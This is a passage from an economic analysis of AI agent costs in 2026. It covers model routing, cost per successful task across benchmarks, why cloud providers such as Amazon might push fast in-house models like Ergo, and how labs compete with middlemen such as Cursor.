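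Routing is already common in coding. GitHub's earlier automatic mode handled more than 9 billion requests in June, and more than half of paying Copilot users let it choose the model, according to IT Brief UK.

### A strong planner with cheap workers

A job can also use several models. A strong model breaks the job into parts, cheaper models do them, and the strong model combines the results.

Some of the saving comes from less rereading. If every agent starts with 10,000 tokens, ten workers taking five steps each read 700,000 tokens in total, while one agent taking fifty steps reads 2.95 million. At a tenth of Opus 5.5's prices, the workers would cost about 13 cents. Allowing 30 cents for the planner, the whole job would cost about 43 cents, compared with $1.50 for Opus alone.

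The team saves about 70% per attempt, but loses some of that saving if it fails more often than Opus alone. Suppose Opus alone succeeds 95% of the time. If checking is free, the team is cheaper as long as it succeeds on more than 27% of attempts. If checking costs $3 per attempt, the team has to succeed on more than 72%.

Workers that can't see one another's conversations can repeat work or make conflicting choices, so the results depend heavily on how well the planner divides the job. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as planners on several kinds of task and recorded accuracy and average cost. Strong planners often got better results for less money, while weak ones needed more exchanges and repeated work. The small Qwen3-30b-a3b often cost more than the much larger Qwen3.5-397b-a17b and did worse. Choosing a weaker planner to save money is therefore a bad idea, even though the planner is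 the most expensive model on the team.

### What agents cost in 2026

Published costs per task are usually averaged over all attempts, including failures. Artificial Analysis, for example, divides the total bill by the number of tasks attempted. Dividing by the number of successes gives a fairer comparison.

*HealthAgentBench* (2026) covers 75 healthcare tasks. *Mint-Agent* (2026) compares Mint-Ag, a small model trained for finance, with larger general models. The table also includes office tasks from *WorkBench Revisited* and the three-hour technical tasks.

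| Test | Model | Success | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WorkBench Revisited* | Claude Fable 5 | 98% | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| *Mint-Agent* | Mint-Ag | 60% | $0.21 | $0.35 |
| *Mint-Agent* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | $0.96 | $1.69 |
| *HealthAgentBench* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% | $1.82 | $3.58 |
| *HealthAgentBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | $4.72 | $8.23 |
| Li and colleagues | Hy4 | 19% | $3.71 | $19 |
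| Li and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 22% | $32 | $145 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | $68 | $163 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 48% | $397 | $838 |

None of these figures includes the cost of human review. In each direct comparison, the cheaper model also costs less per completed task, but the more expensive one usually completes more tasks. In the healthcare tests, Opus 5.5 solved five more tasks than Sonnet 5.5 for an extra $218, or about $44 per additional task, which a hospital might gladly pay.

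Li and colleagues overstated the costs of the three-hour tasks because they applied no discount for cached text. If 96% of Astra's input had come from the cache, as in the earlier example, an attempt would have cost around $60. Their figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also works out at about $2 per million tokens, half that model's list price at the time. At list price and without caching, Sol should have cost about $135 an attempt, so Astra's cost was closer to three times Sol's than six.

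Most of the money in these tests was spent on tasks the models failed to solve. Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. It found 34 of its 36 solutions within the first hour, so a one-hour limit would have saved most of the spending and lost only two solutions. The same limit would have hurt slower models much more, since 42% of solutions across all models came after the first hour.

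Buyers can also adjust how long a model reasons. Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at its highest setting. The next setting down takes 9.4 minutes and scores two points lower on Artificial Analysis's main index. In September, Astra cost between $0.82 a task at the low setting and $3.26 at the highest. Fable 5.1 matched Astra's top score that month but cost $7.63 a task, largely because it generated nearly three times as many tokens.

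Some fast models already do very well at routine business work. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest success rate, 83.6%, and used the fewest tokens. Opus 5 came second and cost the most. Inkling Small, an open-weight model, reached 79.6%, and its model delay averaged under seven seconds, compared with 69 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

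### Work that still needs the best model

Frontier models have their clearest lead on long tasks where the agent must work out what to build. In 30 of the 77 three-hour tasks, the agent saw examples of a scientific or engineering program's output and had to write a program that behaved the same way on new cases. Astra solved 24 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 18, while no other model solved more than nine. On the other 47 tasks, Astra solved 13 and Sol solved 14. With partial credit included, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored almost the same as Astra on those 47 tasks, and its cost per task across the whole test was about a fortieth of Astra's.

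Scores by profession show a similar pattern. In early November, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 a score of 65 in engineering and Gemini 3.8 Flash a score of 38. In strategy and operations the gap was about half as wide, at 61 to 47. The scores don't show how much a gap matters, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. A 16-point gap in law could easily matter more than the 27-point gap in engineering, because an engineer can test code before using it, while a bad clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years.

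Training a model on the particular job can also close the gap. Li, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B in their simulated offices, which raised its success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%, above Astra's 58.3%. The training closely resembled the test, so it would probably help less on unfamiliar work. A company with thousands of similar insurance claims can train a small model this way.

Some tasks are too hard for even the best model. The 77 three-hour tasks included 24 that no model solved, and half of those involved finding and repairing faults in an existing analysis.

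## Why a cloud provider may prefer a fast model to the best one

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released a model called Ergo. It is fast and cheap, but on very long tasks it falls far behind Claude, which Amazon also sells. There is an economic argument for why a cloud provider might still want customers to choose a model like Ergo. It has four premises:

1. Agents use storage, databases and ordinary processors as well as models.
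2. When models get cheaper, customers run more agents.
3. A cloud provider keeps more of each dollar spent on its own model, or on an open-weight one, than of a dollar spent on a model it resells.
4. It can fit such a model to its own chips, which makes the model cheaper to run.

### Complements

Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked through the idea in 1838 with copper and zinc, which foundries melt together to make brass. If zinc gets cheaper, so does brass, and foundries sell more of it. Copper mines then sell more copper without cutting their own price.

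Tokens and ordinary cloud services may be related in the same way. Suppose each agent job needs tokens, at a price of m dollars, and $30 of storage, databases and processors, which cost the cloud $10 to provide. Customers buy

q = 100 − (m + 30)

jobs.

| Price of tokens per job | Jobs | Cloud's profit on its services |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20 | $400 |
| $30 | 40 | $800 |
| $10 | 60 | $1,200 |

Each $1 cut in the price of tokens brings the cloud one more job and $20 more profit. The cloud could gain even more by raising its own prices. With tokens at $10, it would do best to charge $50 for its services, sell 40 jobs and make $1,600 in profit.

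In this example, somebody else sells the tokens. But a cloud provider that resells Claude also takes a share of the profit on expensive tokens, and it loses that share when customers move to cheap ones.

### What the cloud keeps of $100

The figures in this example are invented. A customer spends $100 on agents that run on either a frontier model the cloud provider resells or the provider's own fast model.

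| | Resold frontier model | Cloud's own fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer spends on tokens | $90 | $50 |
| Customer spends on other services | $10 | $50 |
| Cloud's profit on rented compute | $12 | – |
| Cloud's share of the lab's profit | $30 | – |
| Cloud's profit on its own tokens | – | $30 |
| Cloud's profit on other services | $5 | $25 |
| **Cloud keeps** | **$47** | **$55** |

With the resold model, the lab pays the cloud $24 for compute that costs the cloud $12. The lab then gives the cloud $30 of the remaining $66 for reselling the model, which leaves $36 for training and all other expenses. The cloud's $30 is a third of the token price, close to the share resellers took from Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

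The comparison assumes that the customer spends $100 either way, but the fast model is cheaper. If the customer only does the same work as before, the bill might fall to $40, split equally between tokens and services. Spending on services rises because a weaker model tends to take more steps, and each step may run a search or a test. At the same margins, the cloud provider keeps $12 on the tokens and $10 on the services, and the $22 total is less than half of what it earned from the frontier model.

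The cloud's preference for the fast model therefore depends on usage growing:

growth needed = profit given up / profit on the same work with the fast model

which is 47 / 22, or about 2.1 times as much work. At that point the customer is spending about $85, so the cloud can gain even if the customer's total bill falls. A lab that cut its price by 60% would need usage to grow 2.5 times just to keep its revenue level.

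For usage to grow that much after a price cut this large, the price elasticity of demand across the whole market would have to be about 0.8. Demirer and colleagues thought short-run elasticity was well below 1, so it could be too low for the cloud provider to gain at first. An elasticity of 0.8 looks easier to reach over several years, as companies find new uses for agents.

### When the cloud needs less growth, or more

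The cloud loses the $47 if the customer was buying the frontier model through it. But many customers buy directly from the lab, and these sales made up just over half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud earns $17 from such a customer if the lab rents the cloud's computers, and only $5 if the lab rents elsewhere. Moving that customer to the fast model is profitable for the cloud even if usage doesn't grow.

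| Situation | Profit given up | Profit on the same work | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer bought through the cloud | $47 | $22 | 2.1 times |
| Same, but the lab must pay its rent anyway | $35 | $22 | 1.6 times |
| Customer bought directly from the lab | $17 | $22 | none |
| Rival hosts cut the cloud's token margin to 20% | $47 | $12 | 3.9 times |
| Cloud owns the frontier model | $83 | $22 | 3.8 times |

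Take-or-pay contracts make it safer for a cloud to compete with a lab that rents from it. If the lab owes the $24 whether or not it uses the computers, the cloud still gets its $12 of profit after the customer leaves, as long as the lab can pay.

Open weights weaken the case for the fast model, because other companies can host it too and may push down the price of its tokens. At the lower price in the table, the customer pays $30 for the same work and the cloud provider keeps $12. That is 40 cents of each dollar, less than the 47 cents from reselling, so the third premise can fail for an open-weight model.

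A shortage of chips also favours the frontier model, because the cloud earns more on it for each dollar of computing. In the $100 example, the cloud earns $42 on the frontier model's tokens from computers that cost $12, or $3.50 per dollar. It earns $30 on its own model from computers that cost $20, or $1.50 per dollar.

These profits also exclude the cost of training the fast model. If training cost $1 billion, the cloud provider would recover it from the extra $8 it keeps of each $100 only after customers had spent $12.5 billion.

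### Amazon Ergo

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for any one token (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). It costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. The engineer's request from earlier sections costs 5.2 cents on Ergo, compared with 24 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. The fifty-step agent job that cost $1.50 on Opus 5.5 costs about 27 cents on Ergo, including the discount for cached text.

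The same request costs 0.6 cents on OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, about a ninth as much. Amazon is selling a model between the cheapest and the best, and its main advantage is speed. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second, which Amazon says is over twice the speed of models with similar capabilities.

In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) describes Ergo as a model for software engineering and for agents that do office work. The scores it published there, as percentages, suggest where Ergo is good enough:

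| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (tasks from Amazon's businesses) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own test) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

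Ergo does about as well as Opus 5.5 on the two public tests at the top. It scores 20 points lower on AI SWE, whose tasks Amazon kept out of the training data, and solves about a third as many very long tasks. Amazon deserves credit for including some poor results, since it chose which tests to publish and ran many of them itself.

Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on AI SWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, took 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Dividing these costs by each model's success rate gives $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi.

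Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Fried that speed can also improve results, because a faster agent can generate, test and refine its work more times in the same period. Suppose Ergo can make four attempts in the time Opus 5.5 takes to make one. If failures were independent and software could recognise a correct answer, four attempts would raise Ergo's score on the longest tasks from 20.5% to 60%, which is Opus's score. Failures aren't independent in practice, so the real gain would be smaller.

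### Fitting the model to the chips

Amazon also announced Trainium3SR, a system that divides inference between two kinds of chip. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, Amazon's existing Trainium3 chip processes the whole prompt and builds a working memory of the conversation. A new chip then generates the reply, one token at a time.

Reading the prompt and writing the answer need different hardware. A chip can process thousands of prompt tokens at once, so reading speed depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates. When writing, the model has to use its active parameters again for each new token, and the chip can spend much of its time waiting for them to arrive from memory. The new chip holds more of this data in its own fast memory.

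A version called Ergo Turbo writes up to 2,200 tokens a second on the new system. Only some customers can try it so far, and Amazon hasn't set a price (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Turbo could easily turn out to be expensive, and then it would do little to support the argument that cheap models lead to more agents.

Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that Amazon designed Ergo alongside this hardware. This supports the fourth premise, but the advantage isn't limited to Amazon's own models. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models and chips, said AWS would also adapt its partners' models to Trainium3SR. Anthropic already runs Claude on earlier Trainium chips.

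### Giving the model away

Anyone can download Ergo and run it outside AWS. Fried points out that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it, which a company that only makes models can't do. Amazon can also make AWS an especially good place to run Ergo by developing the chips and the model together.

That advantage may not be large. Two days after the launch, nine providers were already selling Ergo, according to *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), although TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), had questioned how easy it would be at first to run the model on other hardware. InferenceNet charged 10% less than AWS, at $0.90 for input and $2.70 for output. Amazon may still run the model more cheaply or faster than these hosts, but it will struggle to charge much more for the standard version.

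Wood's explanation for giving up part of the margin is that customers wanted a capable open-weight model from a trusted American company, because many of the leading ones are Chinese. Some customers want to train the model on their own data or choose where it runs. This is a good commercial reason, and it doesn't depend on complements.

Another possible motive comes from the complement argument. If competition between hosts makes tokens cheaper, customers can afford more agents, and those with data on AWS will probably run many of the agents there. But a customer who runs Ergo and its database on another cloud earns Amazon nothing, so Amazon gains from open weights only if its other services are good enough that customers keep their agents on AWS.

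Ergo can also earn Amazon money without selling many tokens, because a substitute for Claude gives Amazon more leverage when negotiating resale fees. In the resellers section's bargaining example, a weak substitute cut the lab's share of each $100 of gross profit from $62 to $57. Anthropic's marketplace sales produced about $6.6 billion of gross profit in the first half of 2026, so a five-point shift would have been worth about $330 million to the cloud providers combined.

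In 2025, the research firm Forrester called AWS a "grocery store" for AI models and described Amazon's earlier Nova models as its store brand. When Amazon launched Nova in December 2024, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "the cost of compute really matters" as companies expand their use of AI (Fortune, 2024). Amazon's customers also wanted features, such as video, that Anthropic didn't offer.

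### Agents as the cloud's customers

Amazon launched Ergo at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference, where much of the programme was about selling other services to agents. AWS chief executive Matt Garman told Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, "We think about agents as the customers," and called them "the super users of the cloud today".

In Furrier's example of data analysis, a human analyst sends a query, reads the result and decides what to look at next. An agent can split the same question into hundreds or thousands of queries, run them at the same time and then start more to fill the gaps. Agents also use computers for much shorter periods than people do, and Garman said they need them "in milliseconds".

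Much of this work runs on ordinary processors. In a keynote covered by Albertson (2026) in *Agents at the center*, Garman recommended Graviton, Amazon's own general-purpose chip, for agents. He also said that AWS was seeing the most growth in inference, which supports the idea that models are a growing business in themselves.

The share of an agent's cost that goes to ordinary cloud services depends heavily on its work. The fifty-step job on Ergo costs 27 cents in tokens. If a coding agent doing that job needs only a small server for ten minutes, at an illustrative 20 cents an hour, the server adds about 3 cents, or a tenth of the total. If a data agent also runs 200 database queries that each scan a gigabyte, at an illustrative $5 per terabyte, the queries add $1 and raise the share to nearly 80%.

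The complement argument hardly matters for the coding agent, where the cloud would care mainly about its margin on tokens. With the data agent, the cloud could sell the tokens at cost and still do well. The half-and-half split in the $100 example falls between the two, and AWS hasn't published a breakdown that would show which is more typical.

Faster models also make the speed of the other services more important. An office task that took Claude Fable 5 about 25 minutes of writing and 3 minutes of using tools would need about 6 minutes of writing at Ergo's speed. At Turbo's speed, it would need about one minute of writing, and using tools would take three-quarters of the total time. A customer in a hurry would have good reason to pay for a faster database.

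AWS sells controls for agents too. Its new Greenlight service turns a company's written rules into limits that an agent can't override. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, thinks AWS wants agents to rely on its services even when they use another company's model. That is consistent with the complement argument, because services like Greenlight sell better if agents are cheap to run. But this strategy also lets AWS profit from an agent that runs on Claude.

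### Microsoft

Microsoft's position has changed twice since April 2025. That month, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, argued for building models "three or six months behind" the leaders, according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. Waiting made it cheaper to build a model for a specific purpose, and Suleyman saw no need to repeat the leaders' spending. Microsoft could stay behind because it already used OpenAI's best models in its own products.

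A year later, Suleyman wanted Microsoft to have leading models of its own by 2027. "We must deliver the absolute frontier," he told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, 2026). In June, he combined the two aims, telling Semafor that custom models on custom chips could make Microsoft the lowest-cost company at the frontier.

By then Microsoft had already started cutting its own token bill. Semafor reported that some divisions were taking away employees' access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and moving them to Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. This was partly to reduce costs, but Microsoft also wanted its engineers to use Copilot so that it could improve the product.

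In November, Microsoft released seven models and advertised most of them on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) says customers want to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work" at a price they can afford. It also says the main coding model, MAI Code 2, reaches 98% of the quality of GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.

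Those price comparisons flatter Microsoft. DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology site, gives the average cost per task behind them:

| Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | $0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.31 |

Microsoft calculated the cost of its own models at a 50% promotional discount, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026). At full price, MAI Code 2 would cost about 62 cents a task, or 81% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft puts the lighter MAI Code 2 Flash at 65% of the price of GPT-6 Luna, but at full price it would cost 30% more than Luna.

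In Microsoft's comparison, Opus 5.5 cost eight times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, although every type of token costs exactly twice as much on Opus. Opus must have used about four times as many tokens, perhaps because Microsoft ran it at a high reasoning setting. The cost gap would probably be much smaller at a lower setting.

Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes the two as models for everyday business coding, and TrustList notes that Microsoft hasn't yet tuned them for very long agent tasks. GitHub (2026) offers both in Copilot, MAI Code 2 for complex work and Flash for routine edits. Of the two, free and student users get only Flash. Microsoft pays for those users' tokens itself, so a cheap model saves it money even if nobody buys extra storage.

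Microsoft has a similar reason to prefer its own models in Copilot, because when a subscriber pays a flat fee, Microsoft keeps whatever it saves on tokens. 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026) interprets the addition of MAI Code 2 to Copilot as an attempt to move developers away from outside models.

Some evidence suggests that Microsoft has the complement motive too. Agents can now create and change Azure resources directly, 商傳媒 reports, and Microsoft's Agent 365 platform manages more than 50 million agents. The Information's *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers’ AI Costs* reported that Microsoft planned a system in Azure to lower what customers pay to run AI, as part of an effort to fend off Anthropic and other competitors. If agents set up databases by themselves, cheaper agents should lead to more databases, though Microsoft hasn't said how much the 50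 million agents spend.

### Google

Google makes its own frontier models, so it doesn't share the profit with a lab when a customer chooses Gemini. If the cloud in the $100 example owned the frontier model, it would keep $78 of the $90 spent on tokens, plus $5 from other services. That is $83 before training costs, compared with $22 for the same work on a fast model. Usage would have to grow to 3.8 times its original level before the cloud preferred the fast model, so Google has much less reason than Amazon to steer customers away from the best one.

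A fast model can be worth selling even though Google would earn more if the same customer paid for its top model. Gemini 3.8 Flash does very well at routine business work but is far behind the best models in engineering. Without Flash, a company that only needs a model for routine work might buy GPT-6 Luna or a Chinese open-weight model, and Google would earn nothing from the tokens.

*Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 127 tokens a second, less than a third of the speed Amazon reports for Ergo. Google is evidently competing on more than speed.

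### Why clouds still sell the best models

AWS also promoted OpenAI at the conference where it launched Ergo. Albertson reports that the two companies announced a joint engineering service and that GPT-6 on Bedrock will help power customers' agents. Amazon also chose a frontier lab's models for its own security work. According to Haranas, AWS plans to use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Cyber to look for vulnerabilities in code in one of its own products.

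OpenAI is also paying for some of its customers' use of AWS, offering $25 million in AWS credits to encourage companies to adopt its security tools. In this case AWS gets a frontier model to sell and more spending on its services, without building the model or discounting the services itself.

Frontier labs are also among cloud providers' largest customers, and take-or-pay contracts protect that income only as long as the labs stay solvent. Amazon would gain very little from taking Anthropic's customers if Anthropic then couldn't meet its $110 billion commitment. In the $100 example, a cloud provider with a 12% stake in the lab would also own about $4 of the $36 the lab keeps.

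Losing a customer altogether would be worse than losing a resale fee. Suppose the customer in that example also spends $400 on cloud services that have nothing to do with AI, and the cloud keeps half. The cloud earns $247 in total if it offers the frontier model, and $255 if it offers only its own fast model and the customer stays. Dropping the frontier model would then be a mistake if it drove away more than

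(255 − 247) / 255

or about 3% of customers. Few companies move all their data to another cloud for the sake of one model, but some could start their new projects there. Even in the best case for the fast model, a cloud has little reason to stop selling the frontier one. Amazon told Fried that it will keep offering Anthropic's models.

A cloud provider can act on its preference without removing other models. For example, it can make its own model the default in its coding tools or give it the lowest price. Customers who need a frontier model can still choose one, and the provider collects its fee when they do.

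Another explanation is that Amazon and Microsoft sell fast models because they can't yet build the best ones. Hinchcliffe thinks AWS is trying to turn its weakness in models into an advantage in the services around them. Microsoft's plans fit this explanation better than a lasting preference for speed, because Suleyman now wants to reach the frontier. Wood told Fried that Amazon also has "high ambition" for Ergo and its successors. In the $100 example, a cloud that owned the best model would earn more from it than from either alternative unless cheap agents multiplied usage nearly fourfold. So a cloud may well prefer its own fast model to a lab's best one, but it would probably rather own the best one.

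## How competition for profit shapes what AI companies build

A company invests where it expects to keep the return. Suppose a new feature would cost Anthropic $70 million and raise gross profit by $100 million. Anthropic gains from building it only if

share of the extra profit it keeps > cost / extra profit

which is 70% here. On direct sales Anthropic keeps all the extra profit and comes out $30 million ahead. On sales through cloud marketplaces it kept about 59% in the first half of 2026, so the same feature would lose it $11 million. Economists call this a hold-up problem when one company has to spend the money before the two sides bargain over the proceeds.

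Price competition can have the same effect. If a rival copies the feature within weeks and both labs cut their prices, customers get the $100 million and Anthropic still has to pay for the work. So a lab has good reason to invest in products that it sells directly and that rivals can't easily replace.

### Labs build applications

Narayanan and Kapur call this moving "up the stack", and they think it is the labs' most likely way out of the commodity trap. They describe several things a lab can sell above the bare model:

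| What the customer buys | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tokens | The labs' APIs |
| A finished product | ChatGPT, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex |
| Software that knows the company | ChatGPT's company knowledge feature, agents inside a firm's main record-keeping systems |
| Help with reorganising work | Engineers sent to the customer, partnerships with consultancies |
| A "digital worker" | Claude Tag, launched in June 2026 |

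Digital workers could be the most lucrative, because a lab selling them competes for a company's wage bill, which is usually much bigger than its software budget. Narayanan and Kapur also expect customers to resist digital workers the most.

Coding agents are the clearest success so far. Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to 鲍, in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*.

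Other industries have tried the same move with mixed results. IBM became a services company as computers turned into commodities, and eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo. Telecoms companies tried to sell more than bare connections, but most of the value went to the internet companies that used their networks. Business software companies have had gross margins of 75% or more for decades, which is what labs are hoping for. Anthropic's 85% margin is higher, but it has lasted only a short time.

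Selling applications also gives a lab more reason to build models that are cheap to run. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 300 requests costs about $13.20 to serve, at the earlier figure of 4.4 cents per request. If the lab halves that cost, it keeps the $6.60 until competition forces it to lower the subscription price or raise the usage limits. It can also send easy requests to a small model without asking the subscriber to choose one.

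Consulting is slower and needs more staff, but it can lead customers to buy more tokens. Suppose a lab spends $2 million on engineers who redesign a customer's claims department, but charges only $1 million. If the new agents then use $3 million of tokens a year at an 85% gross margin, the lab recovers its $1 million loss in under five months.

Microsoft and Google have an advantage in this market because they can add AI to software that companies already buy. Copilot inside Microsoft 365 or Gemini inside Google Workspace can look free to the customer, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to ask the customer to budget for a new product.

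### Can the customer take it to a rival?

Narayanan and Kapur list five ways that applications could help labs keep customers and charge them more. How well these work depends largely on what customers could take with them if they left.

Stored memory and workflows are probably the strongest barriers to switching. A customer can usually copy its documents and written instructions to a rival lab, but it then has to rebuild search indexes, reconnect its software and test everything again. It may not be able to move a specially trained model at all. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) explain in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that a customer typically uploads its data to the lab, which trains the model and keeps it on its own computers.

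The cleaned data stays useful, though. Qian and colleagues cite a report that Thomson Reuters spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions for training, or eight minutes a question. The company could presumably use the same questions to train another lab's model, paying again for the training but not for most of the lawyers' time.

A digital worker is harder to replace because much of what it has learned may never have been written down. If Claude Tag spends two years with every team in a company, it may learn who approves what and which rules people ignore. Narayanan and Kapur warn that without a way to export that knowledge, the company effectively couldn't get rid of Claude Tag.

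Most of the data that would create this kind of lock-in is still in systems run by companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP. Labs are trying to get around this by controlling the agents that connect those systems. If the connections follow open standards, a customer can replace the agent without replacing the systems it connects.

So far, developer ecosystems do little to keep customers with one AI lab. Windows became more useful as more people wrote programs for it, and a customer who left Windows lost access to many of them. OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT never became popular, and Narayanan and Kapur think Claude still has too few plugins to make switching hard. Training on customers' data could give customers a stronger reason to stay. If one bank lets a lab learn from its work, the lab's product may improve for every other bank, and none of them can take that improvement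 to a competing lab.

A contract keeps a customer only until it ends. A company that has prepaid for $1 million of tokens can't spend that money elsewhere, but it can leave when the credit runs out. Before signing, large buyers can also demand the right to export their work. Competition authorities can examine a contract's terms more easily than they can measure how far customers stay out of habit.

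The habits people form with one AI product partly carry over to another. Someone who has learned to give clear instructions to Claude Code could probably use Codex after a few days. But people can become attached to one model's manner. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested and the company brought it back. A more serious risk is that employees forget how to do the work without AI. Their company would then depend on AI in general, but one lab could still undercut another.

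Charging by outcome creates little lock-in by itself. Suppose an agent saves a customer $120 a job and the lab charges 30% of the saving, or $36. If a rival does the same job for $15, the customer will leave unless switching would cost more than $21 a job. Outcome pricing is therefore mainly a way to charge customers who are already locked in.

Results are also hard to measure fairly. If the lab charges for each support ticket it resolves, customers can put several problems into one ticket, and the lab can close tickets without solving anything. Labs don't yet know enough about most customers' businesses to prevent this.

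### Will labs let their API businesses decline?

According to Narayanan and Kapur, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that people doing the most advanced work will pay high prices for AI labs' own products, while everyone else uses open models. Labs would then neglect their APIs to protect the products with higher margins.

A shortage of compute could push labs in this direction. If an hour of computing earns $8 of revenue through the API and $12 through the lab's own coding agent, the lab will serve its own agent first. Anthropic did something like this in spring 2026, when it blocked some outside software from using its models.

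Cutting off a middleman can easily backfire, however. Suppose a lab makes $40 of gross profit a month on each developer who uses its models through an independent code editor, and $60 on each one who uses the lab's own tool. Withdrawing from the editor pays only if more than

40 / 60

or 67% of those developers move to the lab's tool. If the editor also offers good models from other labs, most of them may simply pick another one from the menu.

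Businesses paying by usage still supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, though this includes some spending on Anthropic's own applications. Labs also cut their API prices heavily during the year, which suggests they want to keep these customers. A more likely version of Lambert's prediction is that labs will keep selling tokens but give their own applications new models and features first.

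### Cursor and the supplier that became a competitor

Cursor began as a code editor that sent most of its work to other companies' models. According to 鲍, an employee told reporters that Cursor accounted for 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue in the early days. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives reportedly assured Cursor that the new tool was mainly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code was earning about $500 million a year more than Cursor. Much of this account comes from Cursor, but the two companies clearly ended up selling to the same developers.

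A lab in this position has a large cost advantage over its customer. Suppose a developer uses $100 of tokens a month at list price. At an 85% gross margin, those tokens cost the lab $15. The lab can sell its own tool for $60 and still make $45 before other costs, while a company that sells an editor and pays list price for tokens would lose $40 at that price. A volume discount would help the company, but the lab it competes with would decide the size of the discount.

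Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.7 billion by spring 2026, but The Information reported a gross margin of −23% for the quarter ending in January, meaning that Cursor spent $123 on serving customers for every $100 it took in. Some AI start-ups, including Cursor, have counted part of their inference bill as marketing, so Cursor's full cost of serving its users may have been higher.

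In January, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting and said the company had to build its own models. Its Composer models start from Kimi, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May.

A small change in the mix of models could make a large difference to Cursor's costs. Suppose the whole $123 went on outside models, and Composer could do a job for a quarter of the price. If x is the share of work that moves to Composer,

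cost per $100 of revenue = 123 × (1 − 0.75x)

Cursor would break even at the gross level by moving 25% of its work and reach a 50% gross margin by moving 79%. The Information reported that the margin had turned positive by the spring, but didn't say how much of the improvement came from Composer.

Training its own models made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic, but the training needed far more computing power than Cursor had. In April, SpaceX said it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). SpaceX completed the purchase in August, at about 22 times Cursor's annualised revenue in the spring.

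SpaceX wanted Cursor's data as well as its editor. It already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Elon Musk said recent versions had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor data. Cursor and SpaceX released Grok 4.5 together in July, before the purchase closed. A middleman's records of what developers ask for and which answers they accept can therefore be valuable to a lab, even when the middleman loses money on every request.

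Other middlemen have less need to train a model from scratch. GitHub sends each job to whichever model suits it, and Google's Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude based on quality and cost. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) argues that whoever makes this choice for a company "owns the customer relationship". If that is right, labs have reason to build their own agents even when they earn very little from them.

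### OpenAI cuts off Cursor, then changes its mind

OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide its next model, Astra, at all. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

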